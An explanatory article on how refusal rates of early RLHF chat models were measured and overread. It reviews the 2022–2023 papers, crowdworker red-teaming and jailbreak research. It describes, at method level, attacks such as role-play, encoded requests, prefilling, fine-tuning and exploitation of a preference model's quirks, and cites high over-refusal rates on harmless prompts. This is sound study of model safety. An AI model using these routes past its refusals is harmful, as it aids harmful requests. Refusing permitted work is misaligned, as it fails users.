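# Why high refusal rates were read as stable harmlessness in early RLHF models

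## What is a refusal rate, and what can be claimed from it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Because some people ask these assistants for help with fraud, violence or other harm, the companies also train them to decline such requests. Testers check that training by sending the model a list of harmful requests. The share it declines is its refusal rate.

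In 2022 and 2023, the usual training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. These models refused most of the harmful requests in tests, and many readers concluded that they were harmless in some lasting way. But researchers then found that a little extra training, or supplying the first few words of the model's answer, could make the refusals disappear.

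### From predicting text to refusing

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software builds an answer one token at a time by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. In the initial training, developers adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next in a huge collection of text. The result is a base model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, pointed out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

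If someone asks a base model for help planning a bank robbery, the model continues the text. On the web, that request might be followed by a joke, a scene from a thriller, a list of similar questions or an actual plan, and the model can produce any of these. It can also produce a refusal, since people write those too. Next-token training makes some continuations more likely than others, but it includes no measure of which is better.

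RLHF supplies that notion. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) used a simpler comparison, in which a crowdworker chatted with the model and chose between two answers at each turn. Workers with ordinary tasks picked the more helpful answer, while workers trying to provoke the model picked the more harmful one. In the second case, training counted the answer they hadn't picked as better.

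Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people can rate, so developers train a separate preference model to predict the human choices. (Ouyang and colleagues call it a reward model.) It takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number, *r*. Only differences between these numbers matter. The predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r(B) - r(A)}}$$

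If a refusal to plan the robbery scores two points higher than a workable plan, the preference model predicts that people would prefer the refusal about 88% of the time.

In the last step the model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the preference model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If this goes on too long, the model drifts towards answers that the preference model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

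$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{model} \parallel \text{starting model})$$

*D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the two models' probabilities become more different, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed under 100, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

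After enough of this, the model refuses the robbery request nearly every time, often with a stock phrase. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study that sorts refusals by type, collected 144 refusals without explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 72% of them were identical. Bai and colleagues had already written that a model can probably score very well on prompts meant to provoke harm by responding with something like "I can't answer that." The model only has to learn to classify requests as harmful, which they expected to be easier than learning to be helpful.

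Other people can change a model's behaviour after its developer has finished training it. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on additional examples. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this to a model with open weights, whose parameters anybody can freely download, run and alter. Another way is prefilling, which doesn't change the parameters. Somebody writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues as if it had written them itself. Developers now test how well models resist prefilling, and in 2026 Anthropic reported a minor regression in this resistance for its model Claude Sonnet 5.

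### How testers count refusals

A refusal rate is the share of a model's answers that are refusals. The calculation is simple, but a person or program must first decide which answers count as refusals, and most of the problems arise in that step.

The oldest common method is phrase matching, which searches each answer for strings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot provide". *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) describes it as the most common conventional approach. It can overcount or undercount refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts, most of them benign, to six commercial models and compared phrase matching with the joint verdict of two judge models (language models instructed to label answers). For GPT-5 mini, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judges gave 20.9%, because the model often opened with a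 refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 7.0% and 11.5%, because it tended to refuse in ordinary conversational wording.

Trained classifiers identify refusals more accurately than phrase matching does. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both methods on answers where its human annotators agreed. A classifier called WildGuard matched the humans on 96.3% of these answers, and phrase matching did so on 90.0%. But the annotators matched one another on only 89.7% to 95.3% of answers. The hard cases were partial refusals, where a model gives some of what the user wanted and withholds the rest.

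Studies define refusal differently, so the label for those cases depends on the study. Suppose the model declines to plan the robbery but explains in general terms how banks protect themselves. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs its human raters to count an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) instructs its judge not to count an answer as a refusal if it declines the core request but gives high-level guidance. Each rule suits its own study, but the two studies' refusal rates are not comparable.

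Some procedures don't label refusals. In *RAS* (2026), a judge model scores each answer 1 if it directly helps with a harmful request and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of requests that succeeded. Subtracting that share from one gives something close to a refusal rate, but not exactly one, because the zeros include answers that ramble about the subject without helping.

A refusal rate can also include refusals the model did not make, because a commercial product can stop a request with a separate filter before the model writes anything. In Jordan's test, a filter of this kind stopped 794 prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals, so about half of a combined count would have come from the filter. Results also depend on the setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts on which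 the answer did not assist the harm. It was 94.67% for the bare model and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where a system prompt (standing instructions ahead of the conversation) includes safety guidance.

Refusals also depend partly on chance, because the software draws tokens at random. Jordan took harmless prompts that a model had refused and sent each one four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of them got a refusal on some tries and an answer on others. These figures are rough and depend on how one treats disagreements between the judges. Still, studies commonly try each request only once, which records a single draw from the model's probability of refusing.

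### Refusals and harmless answers

A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would have a refusal rate of 100% but would be useless. Trained models have drifted some way in that direction. Bai and colleagues found that many of their early models gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The models in Jordan's test refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in one newer harmless set. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) includes a 166-prompt benchmark on which a model scores higher the less it refuses, except in three categories such as self-harm.

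A model can also decline and help in the same answer. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes refused an explicit request and then gave related practical details, in answers framed as harm reduction. A phrase matcher would count these answers as refusals. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts the extreme case, a disclaimer followed by the requested content, as compliance.

A low refusal rate can also mislead, because a model may agree to help but lack the ability. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models hazardous biology tasks and used software to estimate whether the outputs posed a risk. Ten models refused nothing, yet their share of risky outputs ranged from zero to 24.4%, depending mostly on how capable they were at biology. Across all 32 models, refusal rate and risk had almost no correlation. However, the five models that refused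 more than 90% of the tasks all had risky-output rates of 1.1% or less. On those prompts, a very high refusal rate did go with low risk, but lower refusal rates were a poor guide to it.

A model can also answer one request and refuse another for the same information because they are worded differently. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, found that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question in neutral engineering language but refused to give the same details when the wording hinted at bad intent. They attributed this to refusal training, which teaches a model to judge the user's apparent intent even though the danger lies in the content of the answer. OpenAI has since moved to grading the answer, and the main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a "safe completion rate".

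### Three claims from one number

If a laboratory sends 1,000 harmful requests to its new model and records 990 refusals, the refusal rate is 99%. People might make three quite different claims based on that figure.

The *behavioural claim* is that the model refused 99% of these requests, under these conditions, according to this judge. The test supports this almost directly, but the judge still needs to be checked. If it errs as often as WildGuard did in the comparison above, it will mislabel about 37 answers in 1,000, which is more than the ten failures it found. Those ten are easy to read by hand. The more worrying errors would be among the 990 labelled as refusals, where an answer that began with an apology and then helped could go unnoticed. The claim also covers only the requests on the list. If they were a random sample from some larger pool, the refusal rate for the pool would probably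 lie between about 98.2% and 99.5%, but a list written to cover the familiar kinds of harm is not a random sample of what users will send.

The *dispositional claim* is that the model tends to avoid harm across circumstances, including ones that nobody tested. Most people want to know whether this is true, but it goes well beyond the 1,000 requests. To support it, the laboratory would have to vary the circumstances deliberately: other wordings, other languages, long conversations, opponents who adapt to each answer, prefilled answers, and perhaps a round of fine-tuning. It would also have to say which of these count, since a retrained model is arguably no longer the same model. OpenAI added a similar caution to its account of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests a few days after publication, writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

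The *value claim* is that the model avoids harm because avoiding harm is among the things it values. Even solid evidence of a disposition would leave this claim open, since a good spam filter blocks spam in many circumstances without valuing anything. The 990 refusals do little to settle it, because a model that had learned only to recognise harmful-looking requests and produce a stock phrase would have given the same refusals. The early training also did not aim directly at values. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values". Those contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

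Better evidence would come from cases where the two explanations predict different behavior. Suppose the bank robber splits the plan into a dozen innocent-looking questions, and the model's written reasoning shows that it has worked out their purpose. If it has learned only to spot harmful-looking requests, it should answer all of them. If avoiding harm influences what it writes, it should stop answering at some point, even though no single question resembles the ones it learned to refuse.

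## What did the RLHF papers of 2022 and 2023 report and claim?

Most of the papers that introduced the early RLHF assistants did not report a refusal rate. They measured toxic language, asked people which of two answers was more harmful, or counted how often a person could talk the model into breaking a rule. The developers of InstructGPT, the earliest of these models, deliberately left refusals for later. Readers who concluded that RLHF made models lastingly harmless therefore had to infer a general tendency to refuse from one of these measures, and then assume that this tendency reflected a disposition that would hold up in new circumstances. The papers gave little support for the second inference, and some warned against it.

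### What the authors measured

Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they trained InstructGPT, so they allowed the model to produce harmful content if a user asked for it. They first asked contractors to mark potentially harmful outputs, but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how the text would be used. Contractors did mark sexual content, violent content and attacks on protected groups, but these were too rare in answers to customers' prompts to distinguish the models statistically. In the remaining test, for toxic language, the models continued sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, and an automatic scorer and human raters judged how toxic the continuations were.

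InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. This advantage disappeared without the instruction, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to be toxic. These results would make sense if training had mainly taught the model to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that, in most cases, it followed the user's instruction even when this could lead to real harm. They described their models as "neither fully aligned nor fully safe".

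Anthropic trained its models to avoid harm and measured the result by comparing models with each other. In their April 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues had each crowdworker talk to two models at once and pick the better answer at each turn. They used the win rates to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. By this measure, the model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was much less harmful than the one trained on helpfulness data alone.

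The method's strength is that the worker writes a new conversation each time and can adapt to the models' answers. But an Elo score only compares models with each other. If both models planned the bank robbery, the one with the vaguer plan would presumably win, and its harmlessness score would go up. The score also depends on the judges, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The final models had also learned about harm from attacks on earlier models. The last five weeks of data collection added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons but no red-team comparisons, which came from workers trying to provoke harm.

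In December, the same laboratory changed both the training and the test. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements of harm with those of a language model, which compared pairs of answers using short written principles. They then trained the preference model on these comparisons. (Strictly, this is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, although the helpfulness data still came from people.) They again computed Elo scores, this time from 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 versions of the models. But they now told the crowdworkers that when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the request and explained its objection.

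Crowdworkers had been told to mark down flat refusals, and the harmlessness score of the older kind of RLHF assistant fell late in training. The researchers suspected that this was because the assistant had become more evasive. They also had a model estimate how harmful each answer was on a scale from 0 to 4, using 64 hand-picked prompts with 256 answers to each, and warned that the scale might not be well calibrated. On this measure, the same kind of assistant became steadily less harmful. The paper's two measures probably moved in opposite directions because they treat flat refusals differently.

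DeepMind came closest to measuring resistance to attack. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant called Sparrow to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. They then asked each participant to steer a conversation so that Sparrow would break one of 18 rules, and to judge afterward whether it had. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these conversations, and it did much better than the baseline models on most rules.

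Training did not help Sparrow follow its rules on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions or insults. Glaese and colleagues suggested that they had collected too little data on these rules because they wanted to spare their raters upsetting material. Sparrow could also search the web and often found convincing pages that supported the medical advice or even the stereotype.

Glaese and colleagues also stressed that the rules didn't cover everything and would need substantial expansion before real-world use. When they asked participants to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations turned up a harm that none of the specific harm rules covered. A count of broken rules would have missed these harms. It would also miss bias in an assistant that avoids stating a stereotype in any single answer but leans towards stereotypes on average. On Winogender, a test of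 gender stereotypes about occupations, reinforcement learning raised the bias score from 0.06 to 0.10, on a scale from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always with it).

In 2023 the published numbers began to look more like refusal rates. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) stated that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. This figure is relative, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 refused. GPT-4 would answer 9 of 100 such requests if GPT-3.5 answered 50, but about 2 if GPT-3.5 answered 10. OpenAI acknowledged in the same report that it had not solved jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse.

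The GPT-4 Technical Report also reported that human raters preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 real user prompts. OpenAI presented this as an improvement in following what users want. It had removed all prompts with disallowed or sensitive content before the comparison, so the result is not evidence about refusals or safety.

Meta's Llama 2 paper, from July 2023, used the most recognisable form of the test, in which human raters judged whether the model's answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts were unsafe. Of these prompts, 1,351 were single-turn, so about two thirds of the test gave the imagined attacker no chance to respond to a refusal. Meta's researchers cautioned that the results were affected by the limits of the prompt set and by the subjectivity of the guidelines and the raters.

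### What they wrote about the limits

Bai and colleagues gave the plainest disclaimer in section 7.1 of their April 2022 paper, where they wrote that they had "essentially focused on the average-case behavior" of their models. Even if they were convinced that a model was harmless on average, they said, a clear next step would be to look for and eliminate bad behaviour in the worst case. "We have not addressed this question of robustness here", they wrote, and they expected it to become more pressing as models advanced and met conditions unlike their training.

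Bai and colleagues also worried that their techniques might make models aligned only "on the surface", with harmful biases or other tendencies still appearing in subtler contexts. They had already seen something like this. After RLHF, the models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group in the tests, but their gender biases still closely followed those of the underlying language models. The training had made the tone warmer but had apparently left much of the bias in place. Bai and colleagues did not know whether this was due to RLHF itself or to their particular data.

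Bai and colleagues define an aligned assistant as one that *is* helpful, honest and harmless, and a footnote in the same section explains that they mean this "truly, thoroughly, and fundamentally", and not "merely behaviorally" in some limited contexts. The footnote defines their goal, though read alone it could be mistaken for a description of the models they had trained. They aimed to make at least the dispositional claim true, and arguably the value claim, while their experiments supported a behavioural one. A few paragraphs later they admitted that they might have achieved the goal only superficially.

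The word "robustness" is also easy to misread, because nobody was attacking the assistant in these experiments. In the abstract, Bai and colleagues report that they investigated the robustness of RLHF training, and they later describe it as "quite robust" up to about 150,000 training samples. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. Then they trained an assistant to score well with the first preference model and checked its answers with the second.

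Early in training, the assistant's scores from the two preference models rose together. Later, the preference model it was trained against gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the assistant had begun to exploit that model's quirks. The paper uses "robust" here to mean that the two preference models still agreed, and notes that even this agreement was inconclusive because both could share the same blind spots. In section 7.1, the word refers to good behaviour in the worst case, which the paper had not studied.

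Bai and colleagues found one weakness that matters for attacks. In a set of hand-written examples, their preference model scored a polished but inaccurate explanation of American presidential elections far above an honest admission of ignorance. They took this as a sign that their preference models were not adversarially robust. This is a problem for the assistant too, because it was trained with those scores as its reward.

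The other teams also left worst-case behaviour as an unsolved problem. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that contractors could in future search for a model's worst behaviour, label it and add it to the training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues listed robustness as a remaining issue and asked whether models could be made "essentially immune to red-team attacks". They hoped that a large increase in automated red teaming would help. They also warned that, because their method needs less human feedback, developers could more easily deploy models that people had not thoroughly tested or even observed.

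### Who made the stronger claim?

Ouyang, Bai, Glaese and their colleagues did not claim that their models would stay harmless under any attack. The closest they came was in the April 2022 paper, where Bai and colleagues expected one of their over-cautious early assistants to be "very difficult to red-team, but not very helpful". This prediction about resistance to attack went beyond the behaviour they had measured, but they based it on preference-model scores and made it while explaining what was wrong with the assistant. They were more cautious about their method in general, and were optimistic that it offered a reasonable approach to helpfulness and harmlessness "at present capability levels".

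Ouyang and colleagues made a dispositional claim about obedience rather than harmlessness. InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data, and they took this to suggest that it had generalized the notion of following instructions. Their evidence was a handful of examples with hand-picked prompts, and they did not count successes and failures. If they were right, InstructGPT would tend to follow harmful instructions too, which fits how it responded when they asked it for toxic text.

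The papers' headings and abstracts are worded less carefully than their limitations sections. One heading in Anthropic's April 2022 paper reads "Alignment with Human Values Has Many Benefits and Essentially No Cost to Performance". It presupposes that the training had aligned the models with human values, but the points under it are mostly about ability tests, programming and the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. A month earlier, Ouyang and colleagues had explicitly denied that their own training had aligned their models with human values. The abstract of *Constitutional AI* describes "a harmless but nonevasive AI assistant", while the introduction calls the assistant only "relatively harmless", a qualifier that anyone who read just the abstract would have missed. Glaese and colleagues were more careful, and reported both the 8% rule violation rate under adversarial probing and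 the model's biases in their abstract.

Some of the strongest language in these papers is about refusals. Glaese and colleagues called an agent that always responds "I can't answer that" "perfectly harmless", and *Constitutional AI* described evasive answers as "completely harmless". These statements are close to true by definition, since an answer with no content can't help anyone do harm. But they are about a particular answer, or an imaginary agent that never gives any other, so they aren't evidence of what a real model will do with the next prompt. A reader could still easily have gone from "this refusal is harmless" to "this model is harmless", because the papers had already used the word "harmless" for refusals.

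The teams do not seem to have treated the April 2022 model as safe without qualification. Glaese and colleagues described the project's aim, writing that it trained an agent "to be helpful and harmless". In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues made a comparison, calling their own earlier model "significantly more harmless" than a version trained only to be helpful.

The papers are poor evidence of what everyone else believed, including customers, journalists, and researchers who cited these results but didn't produce them. They name nobody who held the stronger view. Evidence of it would have to come from launch announcements, press coverage or later papers that call these models "safe" or "aligned" without conditions. It is therefore uncertain how common the mistake was and who first made it in print. The caveats don't show that it was rare, because readers may have missed them; the April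 2022 paper has "helpful and harmless" in its title, but Section 7.1 doesn't begin until page 35.

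## What did the crowdworkers of 2022 try, and what did they leave out?

Anthropic had people attack its RLHF assistant and published the results a few months after the April 2022 paper. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 people in the United States to get harmful answers from the assistant and several related models. The researchers also released the transcripts, and as far as they knew, nobody else had published attacks on a model trained with RLHF to be safe. In 2022, this was the obvious place to look for evidence that RLHF held up against hostile users. The evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests, partly because of how the researchers measured success and partly because of what the attackers never tried.

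### How the attackers worked

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 307 of the attackers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. The researchers asked the workers to "make the AI behave badly" and chose not to define harm. They offered a few example topics and left the rest to the workers' creativity. Before each attack, the worker wrote a short description of the plan, then chatted with an assistant without knowing which model was answering. As in the April paper, the worker picked the more harmful of two answers at every turn. The researchers asked for four turns, and most conversations had between one and four.

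Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, which leaves about six minutes for each conversation. Payment by the set rewarded speed, and some workers reused one template repeatedly, changing only a word or two. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, so the total number of attacks overstates how many different ideas the team tried.

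The attackers faced assistants in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and of four types:

| Type of model | How it worked | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A base model with one example conversation to make it act as an assistant | 5,152 |
| Prompted | A base model with 14 example conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 answers, and the attacker saw the two that a preference model scored as least harmful | 3,981 |
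| RLHF | Reinforcement learning trained the prompted model to score well with the preference model | 7,871 |

Only about a fifth of the attacks were on RLHF models. Almost half were on the largest prompted model, because the researchers needed those conversations to train the preference model.

### Two measures of success

The first measure was the attacker's own rating, from 0 for no success to 4 for great success. Workers reported a successful attack about 35% of the time. The second measure came from the preference model, which scored each of the assistant's answers given the conversation so far. The researchers kept the lowest score, so one bad answer was enough to lower the score for the whole conversation.

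Both measures showed that rejection sampling made the assistant hard to attack, although Ganguli and colleagues thought that these models tended to stay harmless by being evasive. The preference model's scores showed that RLHF models became significantly harder to attack as they grew and that the largest did as well as rejection sampling, but the attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The abstract includes only the preference model result, that RLHF models are "increasingly difficult to red team as they scale", without identifying the measure.

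That result is partly circular, because the preference model that scored the RLHF assistants under attack had also supplied their reward during training. An assistant could score well because it had become less harmful, or merely because it had learned to give the kinds of answers the preference model overrates.

Suppose the preference model scores apologies too highly, and the assistant learns to apologise before it explains how to rob a bank. The preference model scores the answer as fairly harmless, while the attacker rates the attack a success. Ganguli and colleagues noted in a footnote that RLHF explicitly trains for harmlessness, so they expected high harmlessness scores "by design". They could have checked for the problem with a second preference model trained on separate data, as Bai and colleagues had done in April.

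The trend may still be real. Rejection sampling also used the preference model to choose answers, and its scores stayed flat as the models grew, so using the same model to choose and score answers doesn't automatically produce a rising trend. However, reinforcement learning can push a model much further towards high scores than choosing two answers out of 16 can. The researchers found that differences in the attackers' skill, the harmfulness of their plans or the website they came from couldn't explain the results, but this check didn't address the use of the same preference model for training and scoring. The trend also combines the effects of a larger assistant and a larger preference model, since each RLHF assistant was trained with a preference model of its own size.

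The attackers' ratings also have faults. Three reviewers re-rated the attack in each of 1,000 conversations, half with the largest prompted model and half with the largest RLHF model. The researchers measured agreement among the attacker and the reviewers with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Random disagreement should mostly cancel out, because each size of RLHF model faced more than 2,000 attacks, but a systematic difference would remain. For instance, a larger model might write more convincing harmful answers, and attackers might give themselves higher ratings for those.

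Many conversations with RLHF models scored badly even on the preference model. In one published example, the assistant helped with a harmful request for several turns, making up some of the information, before it refused, so a tester who looked only at the last answer would have counted a refusal.

Anthropic had previously found that prompting models with the 14 example conversations made them much less toxic, especially at 52 billion parameters. That test used RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of sentence openings that OpenAI also used to test InstructGPT. Against live attackers, however, the prompted models did no better than the plain ones by either measure, and the preference model scored the largest prompted model slightly worse than its plain counterpart. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than people who could respond to what the model had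 just written.

### What the attackers left out

The researchers tagged the same 1,000 conversations by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating. Attacks involving non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Terrorism, child abuse and self-harm were rarer. This is roughly what one would expect, since the crowdworkers were told to make an assistant say offensive things and had about six minutes to do it.

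Ganguli and colleagues listed several gaps themselves. The models' training data included Python code, but the researchers saw no attempts to make them write malicious code. Some workers asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, but the researchers doubted that these workers had the expertise to judge the answers. Someone who knows no chemistry can't distinguish a working recipe from a useless one, so a high rating for such an attack may only mean that the answer looked dangerous.

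The third gap, role-play attacks, is a bigger problem for any claim of robustness. In informal tests, the researchers found that the RLHF assistant would produce harmful text if they asked it to play a malevolent character. The data they released contained no attacks of this type, so they knew of at least one successful type of attack that their 324 attackers had missed. They acknowledged that the data were incomplete.

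Anthropic's researchers could have told workers to try code or other specialised topics, but they worried that detailed instructions would stifle creativity and weren't sure how much detail to give. *STAR* (2024) later compared Anthropic's attacks with a set written under much more specific instructions. A map of the conversations' topics showed similar coverage for both sets, with more of the second set's attacks in the areas its researchers were targeting. Vague instructions may therefore have gained Anthropic less variety than it hoped, though this comparison rests largely on visual inspection.

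### Other crowds and automated attackers

Other teams had not filled these gaps. The closest earlier effort was *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), from Facebook AI Research, which collected 5,784 conversations between crowdworkers and chatbots with at most 2.7 billion parameters. These conversations were longer, usually with seven messages from each side. But the workers were looking for offensive language, which the researchers divided into hate speech, personal attacks, profanity and a catch-all category, so a polite and accurate plan for a bank robbery might not count. The labellers, all English speakers in the United States, also disagreed a good deal about whether a message was offensive. Their agreement was 0.53 on a scale similar to kappa.

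Xu and colleagues found that a worker's odds of getting an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further message in a conversation, and by a few per cent with each further completed conversation. They suggested that workers were learning the particular chatbot's weaknesses. If that also held for Anthropic's much larger models, many of its workers stopped while their chances were still improving.

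The result also depended on who judged the replies. Xu and colleagues rewrote their instructions to recommend open questions about sensitive topics instead of obvious swearing. This doubled the odds of an unsafe reply according to the attackers' own labels, but raised them by only about a fifth according to the labels of people who read the conversations later.

They then turned their live attacks into a fixed test. They took 180 of the conversations, had each new model write the next reply, and asked people whether it was safe. Their standard chatbot gave safe replies 55% of the time, which rose to 94.4% with a filter trained on the rest of the attack data. The comparison was fair because every model faced the same attacks. However, the attackers had targeted older chatbots, and nobody in this test had a chance to learn how the new filter worked.

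DeepMind tried replacing the human attackers with a language model. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to generate 500,000 questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot that was prompted rather than trained with RLHF. A classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) judged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%, offensive. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to make the questions more effective, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the attacking model had converged on versions of one successful question about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

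A milder version of this training produced questions about as varied and effective as those in Facebook's data. The automated attacks also found things the crowdworkers had missed. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 appeared nowhere in Facebook's conversations. In exchanges of up to eight messages from each side, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, a pattern that one-question tests can't detect.

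Other gaps remained. Perez and colleagues trained their classifier on Facebook's data, so it had learned what to count as offensive from the earlier crowd. They also restricted their attacks to natural, well-formed language because they wanted to find failures that ordinary users might run into. This left out the strings of apparent nonsense that software can find by searching. They were careful to write that if no question got a harmful reply, that would be evidence of low risk on the kinds of question tested.

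Automated attackers have improved since then, but the variety of their attacks is still hard to judge. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that one method scored well on the usual measures of diversity even though its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

### Why unfamiliar inputs got through

*Jailbroken* (July 2023) was the most direct test of what these gaps meant. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) took 16 harmful requests from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and adapted another 16 from Anthropic's crowdworker data. Asked plainly, GPT-4 refused 30 of the 32 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused all of them. The researchers then tried 28 ways of rewording or disguising each request. For every request, at least one of these got an answer from each model.

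To check that they hadn't tailored the attacks to these 32 requests, they tried their three best attacks on 317 new requests that both models had refused without an attack. At least one of the three worked on 96% of the new requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. They counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its accuracy, so the figures measure how easily refusals failed and may overstate how much practical help an attacker got.

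Wei and colleagues gave two reasons for these failures, the first of which they called *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Most of the time these aims are compatible, but an attacker can add harmless-looking instructions that an ordinary refusal would break. The model then has to disobey the instructions or start answering. Once it has started, its original training favours continuing, because text on the web seldom reverses itself mid-paragraph.

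They tested this by changing the extra instructions and leaving the rest of the attack alone. When they swapped a key phrase for a neutral one, the success rate of one attack on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the instructions in another attack, its success rate fell from 25% to zero. The test used only 32 requests, but the results suggest that the attacks succeeded because of the conflict, not merely because of the extra text.

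Wei and colleagues also argued that the conflict is inherent in RLHF, because its usual objective penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. This argument may apply less to Anthropic's early assistants, because Bai and colleagues had found the penalty almost negligible in training them.

The second reason is *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns language from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand some requests that it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues showed this with requests written in a standard computer encoding. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand them, but GPT-4 could, and it answered about a third of them in one such attack.

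In this case the more capable model was easier to attack, whereas Anthropic reported in its abstract that larger RLHF models were harder to attack. Both can be true, because a larger model may resist people who chat with it in the usual way and still be open to inputs that a smaller model wouldn't understand.

Several other kinds of input expose a similar mismatch, and Ganguli and colleagues describe none of them among their crowdworkers' attacks. Translating a request into another language could get past refusals while the model still understood it. Very long prompts also worked once models could accept them. Encoded text is now common among expert attackers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 attacks, mostly from experienced testers, and 19 of them used it. Software can also search for inputs that look unnatural to people but work very well, and *Capability-Based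 Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often fail to find these. The crowdworkers, who typed in Anthropic's chat window, also could not fine-tune the model or write the start of its answer.

Developers can train a model against the kinds of attack they know about, but this may not protect it from others. Anthropic seems to have trained against the role-play attacks that its own researchers had found. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, and even refused a harmless request in the same format. Other attacks still worked on all 32 requests.

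Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the models or their training data, so their evidence for both reasons is indirect. For example, they inferred from GPT-4's behavior that encoded requests were missing from its safety training.

### What later work adds

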